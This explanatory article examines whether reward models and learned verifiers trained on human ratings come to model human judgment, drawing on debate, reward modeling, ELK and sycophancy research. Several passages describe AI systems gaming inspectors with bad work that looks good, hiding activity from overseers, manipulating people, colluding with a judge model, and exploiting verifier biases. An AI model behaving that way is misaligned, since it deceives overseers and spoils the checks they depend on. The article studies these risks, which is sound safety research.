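# Learned verifiers trained on human ratings as hidden models of human judgment

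## Why replace a human judge with a computed one

A learned verifier is a neural network that scores answers or arguments, and its scores are used to train another AI system. Developers use verifiers because human review is slow and expensive, and because AI systems may come to produce work that no person can check unaided. Some safety researchers also argue that training on human approval pushes a system toward whatever people approve of, true or not, and that a judge made of code would not.

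Many verifiers, however, learn from human ratings, which are labels that record what a person approved, preferred or believed correct. A network trained on these labels may become a human model, meaning a learned component that predicts human approval, preference or belief, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. If it does, the computed judge still relies on a prediction of human judgment, learned from the training data.

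How much of human judgment does such a verifier contain, and do AI systems that train to win arguments before it get better at persuading people? These questions are separate, because a verifier could contain a good deal of human judgment and still have a quirk that people don't share, such as a weakness for some odd turn of phrase. A system could win every time with such a judge-specific exploit, which would spoil the training but give the system no power over human listeners. A computed judge was supposed to prevent human-directed persuasion, which is skill at making people accept a claim regardless of whether it is true.

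### Debate and its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training game for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, nobody has to run the debates, because the developer only needs the opening answer.

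"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge only has to check one small fact about passports instead of weighing everything for and against the two places.

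The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues leave that claim to experiment, but support it with an analogy from complexity theory in which the judge is any algorithm that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Such a judge can settle NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check, by checking a single submitted answer. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle PSPACE problems, which can be solved with a modest amount of memory, however long they take. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. She must also state how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob names that half. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number. The judge then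 tests whether that number is prime, so no step depends on human opinion.

The 2018 paper includes other cases without a human judge. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, as a debate model whose judge is the rules of Go. Their one experiment used a small image classifier as judge. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the classifier saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. When the six pixels were random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When they were picked by an honest player and a liar, who had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The classifier had been trained by supervised learning on digit images, so its mistakes came from misreading digits and did not come from anyone's taste in arguments.

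For debates in ordinary language the intended judge was a person, but Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict that person's judgments. There might not be enough human time to judge every debate, so this reward predictor would judge most of them. They expected it to need less capability and less training data than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Showing the same debate to the predictor and a person would test how well their judgments matched. They returned to the idea when they asked whether debate can compete with training in simulated environments, which has no human bottleneck. They did not present the predictor as a protection against manipulation. For that they relied on the opponent, who can win by exposing a misleading statement, though they conceded that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds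 dangerous".

Researchers now call a learned verifier a reward model if it is trained on human comparisons or ratings and outputs one number per response. The technique comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), and it runs three processes at the same time. The system in training acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. A person compares pairs of short clips of the system's behavior. The reward model updates to fit all the comparisons collected so far. The system's reward always comes from this model, which is trained only to reproduce the person's choices, and never directly from the person.

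In a later and more detailed design, the human judge is simulated from the outset. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to make before trusting an AI research agent trained by debate. The design includes a "simulated human judge who determines the winner", and the developer needs separate evidence for two claims about it. The first is that the people being simulated have bounded systematic error about reality, and the second is that the simulation has bounded systematic error about those people. Random errors should average out over training, so Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments that play on human biases or emotions. For the simulation, their main fear is a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the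 system in training. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

On this plan a more faithful human model is simply a better judge.

### The case against human models

In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) argued that the same fidelity to human judgment is a hazard. They distinguished what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate whether they have got it, such as approving something that looks good after a limited inspection. They used "human models" to mean models that capture the procedures. A very accurate predictor of human yes/no approval would be a typical case, and optimizing hard against it risks breaking the link between approval and what people want.

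Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a transit system. Engineers ask an advanced AI to design one for a new city. They first try the AI on invented city data, and its designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much this should reassure the engineers depends on whether the AI was built with a model of human approval. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about its inspectors, it can make a design that looks good only by making one that is close to good. If it also models the inspectors, it can make a bad design that looks good wherever that is easier than making a good one. The inspection is then no longer an independent check, because the AI has already used what the inspectors look for to shape the design. They compare this to a student who studies past exams, whose score rises but becomes a worse measure of how well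 the student understands the subject.

They also argue that modeling people makes design mistakes more dangerous. A good psychological model of people makes it much easier to hide activity from overseers, find loopholes or manipulate people outright. They write that designs that model people well are very close to designs that manipulate them, so a small bug in a system that models people could have much worse consequences than the same bug in a system that does not. For example, mistakenly putting a minus sign instead of a plus in front of an objective would have little effect if the objective were about puzzles, but a large one if it encoded human values. Garrabrant later argued, in an exchange with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, that the two kinds of system are close in the sense that an overseer would find it hard to tell them apart.

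The argument about closeness is an intuition, since nobody has a measure of distance between designs. It also applies less well to a learned verifier than the audit argument does. Kumar and Garrabrant were considering a single system that contains a model of people. In debate before a learned verifier, the human model (if there is one) is in the judge, and the debaters are exposed to it only through the scores they receive. Whether they gain a working knowledge of people from those scores is an empirical question, and the answer to the second of the two questions above depends on it.

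Kumar and Garrabrant count debate among the approaches with human modeling built into the basic setup, along with amplification (training a system on a person who calls on copies of that system for help) and several others. They add that technical results from these areas might in some cases carry over to a setup without human modeling, if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" replaced the human feedback. They do not describe that system further, and the rest of their post gives reasons why it would be hard to obtain. People most want help with tasks that they cannot specify without referring to what people want, such as designing a transit system for passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case for avoiding human models as decisive, and they call for work without human models alongside the work that uses them.

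### What a passed audit is worth

The audit argument is easier to assess with figures, which here are purely illustrative. Suppose that half of all the transit designs a system produces are good, and that a human check passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, 45 good ones and 10 bad ones pass, so a design that has passed is good with probability 45/55, or 82%. In general, with $g$ for the share of designs that are good, $a$ for the pass rate of good designs and $b$ for the pass rate of bad ones,

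$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}.$$

Now let training against a model of the inspectors raise $b$ and leave everything else alone.

| Bad designs that pass | All designs that pass | Passing designs that are good | Share of good designs needed to keep a pass worth 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 82% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 82% |

When 90% of bad designs pass, the check is useless, because a design that passes has a 50% chance of being good, the same as before the check. The overall pass rate in the second column rises from 55% to 90%, so engineers who track how often people approve of the system's work would see steady improvement.

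A defender of human feedback should object that the calculation holds the share of good designs fixed, even though training on human approval also teaches a system to make better transit designs. The last column shows how high that share would have to rise for a pass to be as reliable as it was at the start. If bad designs come to pass half the time, it must rise from 50% to 71%. That could well happen, but the engineers cannot tell from the approval rate whether it has. A 70% approval rate fits the middle row of the table, where a design that passes has a 64% chance of being good. It equally fits a system whose designs have improved to 71% good while the check still stops four bad ones in five, and there the chance is 92%. To tell these cases apart, the engineers need some source of information about the designs other than the inspectors' approval.

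Removing the human model from the training signal does not remove every pressure on $b$. When a design fails the check, engineers tend to debug the system and try again, and over many rounds the systems that survive are the ones whose flaws the check misses. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this but think it much weaker than pressure inside the training loop, which acts far more often. (Drawing another design from an unchanged system is harmless by comparison: the 82% still applies to whichever design passes.)

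### Four kinds of judge

Much confusion about computed judges comes from treating them as one thing. They differ in where their standard of a good answer came from.

Debate was designed for a human judge. But people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion (belief bias), and Irving and colleagues leave open whether human judges are good enough for honesty to be the winning strategy. They suggest majority votes, better instructions and practice as possible remedies. With a human judge, the human model is no longer hidden, and a debater trained on the verdicts is trained directly on human psychology.

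A reward model replaces the person with a network fitted to the person's choices. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a typical one to predict which of two websites a user will prefer. It adds a single-number output to an existing model and fits it to recorded preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. Modeling human judgment is the stated purpose here, but the same component would defeat the purpose of a debate proposal meant to avoid human models.

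A language-model judge is a language model instructed to give a verdict, and it need not have seen any human ratings of the task. The same study also used an off-the-shelf model as a judge, showing it each pair of websites in both orders because such judges tend to favor one position. The study had the model predict which website a person would prefer and check whether a website's listed requirements worked. One network can therefore serve as a human model or check facts, depending on the instruction. But the instruction probably doesn't separate the two roles cleanly, because a language model has learned almost entirely from human text. Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human text and video to be much likelier to produce human models than training in a computer-generated world.

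Most current work on training debaters uses judges of this type. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to argue both sides of mathematics problems before a weaker, frozen model. They told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, sampled its verdict eight times and used the average as the reward. Some developers narrow the judge's discretion further by giving it the right answer. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small language model receives the question, the true answer and the proposed answer, and returns yes or no. This leaves little room for human opinion, but someone must know the answer beforehand, and debate is meant for questions where nobody does.

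The last of the four is a small verifier trained on outcome labels, which record whether an answer was correct and require no human raters. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect solely by its final answer, and trained a network to predict the mark. A solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still count as correct, so the verifier may learn to accept some bad reasoning. Solutions that fool a verifier trained without raters can also fool people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict correctness, and people judged solutions less accurately when they came from models trained to deceive those verifiers.

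An exact checker, such as a program that compares an answer with the known correct one or runs submitted code against tests, uses no human ratings.

Even then, some information about people leaks through. Kumar and Garrabrant note that an abstract puzzle carries information about whoever designed it, and the same must hold for whoever chose the tests. This leakage is tiny compared with that from a network fitted to thousands of human verdicts, and it reveals something about what people care to ask but much less about what they will fall for.

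Judges also differ in what their builders measure them against. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) imagines an "oracle" that returns the true verdict on every response, and treats both human annotators and language models as noisy approximations to it. Since nobody has the oracle, developers usually score a verifier by its agreement with a more trusted one, and the paper warns that a verifier can agree with the trusted one and still be wrong. If the trusted verifier is a group of people, developers who choose the candidate with the highest agreement are also choosing the best available model of human judgment, whatever it was trained on.

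### Three senses of a hidden human model

"Hidden human model" can mean at least three things, each a stronger claim than the last, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

*Opinion beyond truth.* The verifier's scores carry information about human opinion that the truth of the answer does not already supply. If $V$ is the score, $H$ the opinion of a human rater and $T$ the truth, the condition is that the mutual information $I(V;H \mid T)$ is above zero. This quantity measures how much $V$ and $H$ reveal about each other when $T$ is already known. Some more invented figures show why the condition matters even when it doesn't indicate how accurate the verifier is. Of 100 false answers, people would accept 20. One verifier accepts 20 of the 100 without regard to human opinion, so on average people would accept 4 of those 20. Another verifier also accepts 20, but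 people would accept 12 of them. The two verifiers are equally accurate on false answers. Suppose a system trains against one of them until it produces only false answers that the verifier accepts. With the first verifier, 20% of those answers would pass a human check on average, the same share as before training. With the second, 60% would pass, so $b$ in the audit calculation rises from 20% to 60% even though no person took part in the training.

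Some false answers are more plausible than others, so a verifier trained on outcome labels may misjudge the same ones as people do. A positive result on this measure therefore does not prove that the verifier learned its judgments from raters.

*Shared errors on new cases.* The verifier predicts the mistakes that people will make on questions outside its training data. A network could predict the part of human opinion that the truth doesn't explain just by memorizing the ratings it was trained on, but that would be of little use to a debater arguing a new question. Researchers can test for shared errors by giving people and the verifier new questions with known answers, then checking whether the verifier makes the same mistakes on the questions people get wrong. Overall agreement, which the 2018 proposal would have measured by showing the same debate to both, is a poor substitute because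 even a judge with no model of humans would agree with people on easy questions that both get right.

*An internal rater.* The verifier represents the human rater and computes its score by predicting that person's reaction. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the distinction for a slightly different machine. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show, and a network called the "reporter" is trained on human answers to questions about what is happening in the vault. The reporter could be a direct translator, which puts the system's own picture of events into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the same video. As long as the people who supply the training answers understand what they see, both reporters give the same answers, so training cannot distinguish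 them. If the diamond is stolen and the camera has been tampered with so well that a person would not notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training answers include human mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not.

The same ambiguity appears if a reward model takes the place of the reporter and the correctness of an argument takes the place of the diamond. Human ratings contain mistakes, so a verifier that fits them perfectly has to model the raters in some fashion. It might contain an internal model of a rater, or it might share human errors on new cases through a crude cue, for instance by scoring long answers higher because raters liked them long. Telling these apart requires looking at the network's internal computation. *ELK prize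 results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the report by Christiano and colleagues, describes one way to do this. A human simulator performs inference in the person's own model of the world, so it probably contains a description of that model, and one could compare its workings with those of a network already known to predict human behavior. The two kinds of verifier would differ when debaters move to topics that nobody has rated. A crude cue such as length can be found and penalized, but a verifier with an internal rater would make the rater's mistakes on those topics too.

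## What a verifier learns from human ratings

The same training procedure can produce a verifier that relies on crude cues or one that contains an internal rater. The procedure starts with people comparing responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then replaced a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.

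### From a choice to a loss

Call the prompt $x$, the response the person picked $y^+$ and the other one $y^-$. The reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $w$, gives each response a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the person picks $y^+$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+;w) - r(x,y^-;w)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

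The loss for that pair, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\ell(w) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+;w) - r(x,y^-;w)\big).$$

If the response the person picked scores one point higher than the other, the model gives that choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

This formula does not depend on whether either response is true. Suppose many raters judge the same pair and a share $P$ of them pick the first response, while the verifier gives that pick a probability $q$. The average loss is $-P\log q - (1-P)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q = P$. Now suppose the first response is false and the second is true, but 60% of raters pick the first. A verifier that predicts the 60% has an average loss of 0.67. A verifier that detects the falsehood and gives the true response a 70% probability has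 an average loss of 0.87, so training moves it toward the first verifier's prediction. Adding more raters would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal case of unlimited data and a network that can fit any set of scores. In that case, if some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities, training finds it, and any systematic bias in the result is "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". They contrast this with rewards from software tests or a proof checker, where a bias means somebody specified the check wrongly.

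The loss depends only on gaps between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy and that its raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. OpenAI shifted its model's scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. This matters when a verifier judges a debate, because a verifier trained only on comparisons has learned which of two responses people prefer, and it will still score one higher when both are wrong.

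Training also combines the judgments of different raters. *Training language models* reports an experiment that split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not seen, so most of what they learned was common to the contractors. These figures can't show whether the common part was good judgment or shared mistakes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a group of raters, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses. For example, if half the raters pick a confident answer over a plain one 96% of the time and the other half pick it 50% of the time, the data look the same as if everyone picked it 73% of the time. A verifier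 fitted to these data predicts the average rater, and its score doesn't identify which raters are most swayed by confidence.

### A claim stated confidently or plainly

In a simple example, a rater's chance of approving a claim depends only on whether the claim is true ($t = +1$) or false ($t = -1$) and whether its author states it confidently ($s = +1$) or plainly ($s = -1$). All four combinations are equally common. The rater's log-odds of approval, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of approval to the chance of rejection, are $a\,t + b\,s$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$.

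| Claim | Log-odds of approval | Share of people who approve |
|---|---|---|
| True, confident | 1.5 | 82% |
| True, plain | 0.5 | 62% |
| False, confident | −0.5 | 38% |
| False, plain | −1.5 | 18% |

These raters are decent judges. They approve of any true claim more often than any false one, and a claim's truth affects their approval twice as much as its tone does.

The size of $b$ is invented, but the direction of the effect is based on evidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the three researchers carefully marked a subset to estimate the true error rate. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They reported more factual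 errors in the unsure texts than in texts written without such instructions, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers expected this effect, which may have biased their marks. A second group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated strongly (0.68) with a third group's ratings of assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues leave open which caused which, because better answers may also sound more assured.

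The four approval rates can be converted into pairwise choices without any new assumption about tone. Suppose a rater considers two claims independently, and the developer keeps the pair only when the rater approves of exactly one. The probability that the rater approved the first claim is then $\sigma$ of the first claim's log-odds of approval minus the second's, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. By this formula, raters pick a true plain claim over a false confident one 73% of the time, and a false confident claim over a false plain one equally often.

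With enough ratings of either sort, a verifier that can detect both truth and tone recovers $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, because no other weights reproduce the raters' choices. A verifier trained on outcome labels gives confidence a weight of zero, because in this example confident claims are true no more often than plain ones. Both verifiers learn only what predicts their labels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that exploits surface cues because they predict the chosen response in its training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) fitted an equation of the same form to an existing reward model, with 19 features of a text in place of $t$ and $s$, and found that both eloquence and harmlessness raised its scores.

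In the fitted verifier, a confident claim scores one point ($2b$) more than a plain claim with the same truth value. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this result for another bias, sycophancy, in which an answer endorses a user's false belief. They compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user. The learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when the raters' log-odds of picking the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are above zero. This average can be negative even when raters favor agreement in most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections, each by 60% to 40%, but loses to the tenth, an outstanding one, by 99% to 1%. The average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. When no set of scores fits the raters exactly, the result still holds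 if the bias is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

### Measuring the leak

The leak is the mutual information $I(V;H \mid T)$ between the verifier's score and a human rating once the truth is known. In the example it is easy to compute. Let $h(p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes/no event with probability $p$. For a true claim of unknown tone, the chance of approval is 72%, halfway between 82% and 62%. The verifier's score reveals the tone, which leaves less uncertainty:

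$$I(V;H \mid T) = h(0.72) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(0.82) + h(0.62)\big] \approx 0.855 - 0.821 \approx 0.035 \text{ bits}.$$

The figure is the same for false claims by symmetry. Knowing whether a claim is true gives 0.145 bits of information about the rating, about four times as much.

Stating a false claim confidently raises its approval from 18% to 38%, even though the leak is only 0.035 bits. The leak measures how much knowing the tone helps an observer predict one person's rating, and one rating is mostly noise. The best guess for a false claim is "reject" whether the claim is confident or plain, so knowing the tone never changes the guess. But a speaker can choose the confident tone every time and gain 20 more approvals per hundred listeners than by speaking plainly. The leak also shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the approval rates. If $b$ were 0.25, the leak would fall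 to about 0.009 bits, a quarter of its former size, but confidence would still raise approval of a false claim from 22% to 32%.

The measured leak depends on how common each tone is in the test data. If only one claim in 20 is confident, the leak in this example drops to about 0.007 bits, although neither the verifier nor the raters have changed, and a speaker trained against the verifier could make every claim confident. The leak also doesn't measure the size or sign of the weight the score gives to confidence. A noiseless score that includes confidence with a weight of 0.01 reveals the tone just as surely as one with a weight of 0.5, and so does a score that penalizes confidence. A measured leak therefore shows that the score contains information about human opinion, but the weight is also needed to tell which way that information would push a speaker.

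### Why ratings alone cannot separate values from errors

The ratings alone don't show whether $b$ is an error. People may be fooled by confidence, or they may enjoy confident answers for their own sake and rate with perfect accuracy. The four percentages in the table would be the same in both cases.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It models a person as a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behavior and carries all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, $\pi = p(R)$. The first theorem states that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. This is true because a planner may ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. Watching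 more behavior doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the behavior perfectly.

When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, and most of their paper is about why this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, or that the person wants exactly whatever they happen to do. Another, about as complex as the sensible explanation, is that the person hates everything we think they love and always chooses what they like least. For the raters above, this would mean that they want plain falsehoods and reliably choose against their own wishes.

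The sign-flip result is solid. Armstrong and Mindermann give only a qualitative argument that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones, and they call this claim a conjecture. They don't conclude that people's values are unknowable. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

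For a factual claim, the missing assumption is that a person who asks a question wants the true answer, which is easy to accept. Under that assumption, $b$ is an error. For the transit system that Kumar and Garrabrant imagined, it is much harder to say which part of the engineers' approval reflects their taste and which part comes from being impressed.

Standard reward modeling doesn't separate raters' preferences from their errors. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry formula include a rationality parameter $\beta$ that multiplies the gap between scores, with a low value representing careless raters. But $\beta$ scales $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, so it can represent random slips but not a pull toward confidence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary $\beta$ from one comparison to the next. They assume that bias obscures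 people's true preferences, and use a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a bias. The normative assumption therefore comes from outside the ratings, though from a model that itself learned from human writing.

### Direct translators and human simulators

Nothing so far settles how a verifier arrives at its scores. Christiano and colleagues imagined two reporters for the guarded diamond, a direct translator and a human simulator. In the confidence example, the direct translator corresponds to a verifier that works out whether a claim is true, and the human simulator to one that predicts how a rater would react.

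The leak measures how strongly mistaken ratings favor the simulator in training. A verifier that detects truth and ignores tone can at best predict 72% approval for true claims and 28% for false ones. The simulator predicts all four percentages, which lowers its loss by 0.035 bits per rating, exactly the leak. Over 100,000 ratings, that adds up to about 3,500 bits, ample evidence for learning one extra weight.

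If a developer keeps only claims easy enough that raters never misjudge them, the simulator loses this advantage and the two tie, as they do on the diamond questions that people answer correctly. Training may then produce whichever is easier for the network to represent.

The simulator may well be simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people in that world who see only coarse totals and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and the patterns get longer as the objects get bigger. A simulator needs only the rough rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly. The example shows that the simulator can be simpler, not that it usually is. But they want training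 methods that work in every conceivable case, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a method. The simulator also seems likely to be simpler for a small verifier judging expert arguments, since checking a difficult claim probably takes more computation than guessing whether it will sound right to a reader.

Better labels help, up to a point. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer gets some of these cases wrong, but the translator gets them right. The equivalent for a verifier would be outcome labels on the claims that raters misjudge. In the confidence example, adding correctly labeled confident falsehoods would push $b$ toward zero. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could also fit the new labels by simulating a more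 thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that depends on facts no person understands.

Changing the training objective instead of the labels has had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the AI system they report on. A human simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

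### How much opinion each kind of label holds

Developers choose the labels, and their choice affects how much can leak. The table extends the confidence example to four kinds of label. The first row comes from that example, and the weights in the other rows are guesses chosen to show how the comparison works.

| Label | $a$ | $b$ | Approval of a false claim, plain | Approval of a false claim, confident | Bits about truth | Bits about tone, once truth is known |
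|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or approval | 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 38% | 0.145 | 0.035 |
| Judgment under a short time limit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 29% | 52% | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Correctness marks by people, step by step | 2 | 0.25 | 10% | 15% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| Outcome label | no limit | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Preference ratings depend a good deal on opinion because raters may weigh any quality of an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, and that reasonable annotators may disagree. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did, which fits a small $a$. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because raters who put a mistaken belief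 in the prompt will like answers that repeat it.

A time limit probably lowers $a$ more than $b$, since checking a claim takes longer than noticing its tone. Horter and colleagues cite established research showing that time pressure makes people more prone to cognitive biases. In the second row, a rushed rater approves of a false confident claim (52%) slightly more often than a true plain one (48%), and a single rating carries more information about tone than about truth. This row applies to debate if the human judges whose ratings trained the verifier had to read a long exchange in a few minutes.

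Asking people to mark each step of a solution right or wrong should raise $a$, because a single step is easier to check than a whole argument, but it doesn't remove opinion. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark whole texts, not steps. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether a text refused the request and only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. When the researchers included texts that answered a different prompt, crowdworkers marked these as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence each mark.

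Outcome labels hold no rater's opinion, and the last row shows the ideal case in which the label always records the truth.

### What the network brings from its earlier training

Even with perfect outcome labels, a verifier can absorb human judgment from the language model it is built on. Few verifiers are trained from scratch. OpenAI built its reward model from GPT-3, which was trained on a broad range of internet text, and Revel and colleagues describe a reward model as essentially a language model with a linear head, a last layer that takes a weighted sum of the features computed by the layers below. To predict human writing, a network has to learn a lot about how people argue and what they find plausible. According to Horter and colleagues, language models tend to adopt human cognitive biases during both pretraining and later fine-tuning. Training on outcome labels then largely reweights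 existing features, some of which describe people.

Such a feature keeps its weight if it predicts the outcome. In the example, confidence got a weight of zero because confident and plain claims were equally likely to be true. Suppose instead that 60% of confident claims and 40% of plain ones are true, and that the verifier has only partial evidence about each claim. The best predictor of the outcome label then adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ to the log-odds of a confident claim and subtracts the same from a plain one. That is close to the raters' 0.5, even though no human ratings were used. The stronger the verifier's own evidence, the less this adjustment matters.

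If the developer adds confident falsehoods until confident claims are true only 40% of the time, the same rate as plain ones, a verifier trained on outcome labels drops its weight on confidence to zero, while one trained on human ratings keeps it at 0.5 because the raters respond to the confidence itself. But the developer can only balance cues that somebody has thought of. Balancing "what a typical reader would believe" would be difficult, since typical readers are right more often than not on most questions with reliable outcome labels.

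A network can also contain information about people that doesn't affect its score. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses small classifiers called probes to search a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, for patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. This assumes that a network can represent one thing and output another. A verifier could likewise hold an accurate model of its readers that doesn't affect its scores. Debaters learn only from the scores, so this hidden model would not affect their training. That could change if a developer later retrained the verifier's last layer on human ratings. A small number of ratings might be enough, because the network would already have the features.

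## How closely existing verifiers reproduce human judgment

Several research groups have tested real verifiers, mostly openly released reward models, for the opinions and inherited features that training can leave in them. When the first test appeared in 2025, no major AI developer had released its own reward model. Some results show verifiers copying human judgment, and others show them departing from it.

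### Opinion in the ratings

A verifier can learn a preference from human ratings only if the ratings contain it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in a public set of human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. They labeled the responses with features, such as whether a response was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to pick a response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and also more likely to pick a truthful one. In a sensitivity analysis, agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features.

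*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this account. It uses a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid to evaluate three collections of human preferences, one of them Anthropic's. The preferred responses validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Agreeing with a user who is right is also accurate, so part of the apparent preference for flattery may be a preference for accuracy, which doesn't count toward the leak.

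### Scoring every word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary as the answer. The models were built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, open language models with vocabularies of about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

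Two of the patterns resembled known human biases, the first of which concerns framing. When the question asked for the greatest or the best thing, the scores distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, this reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues compare this to an experiment on choosing a vacation, in which people tend to pick the trip with more good points when asked which of two they prefer, and the one with more bad points when asked which they would cancel, even when it is the same trip.

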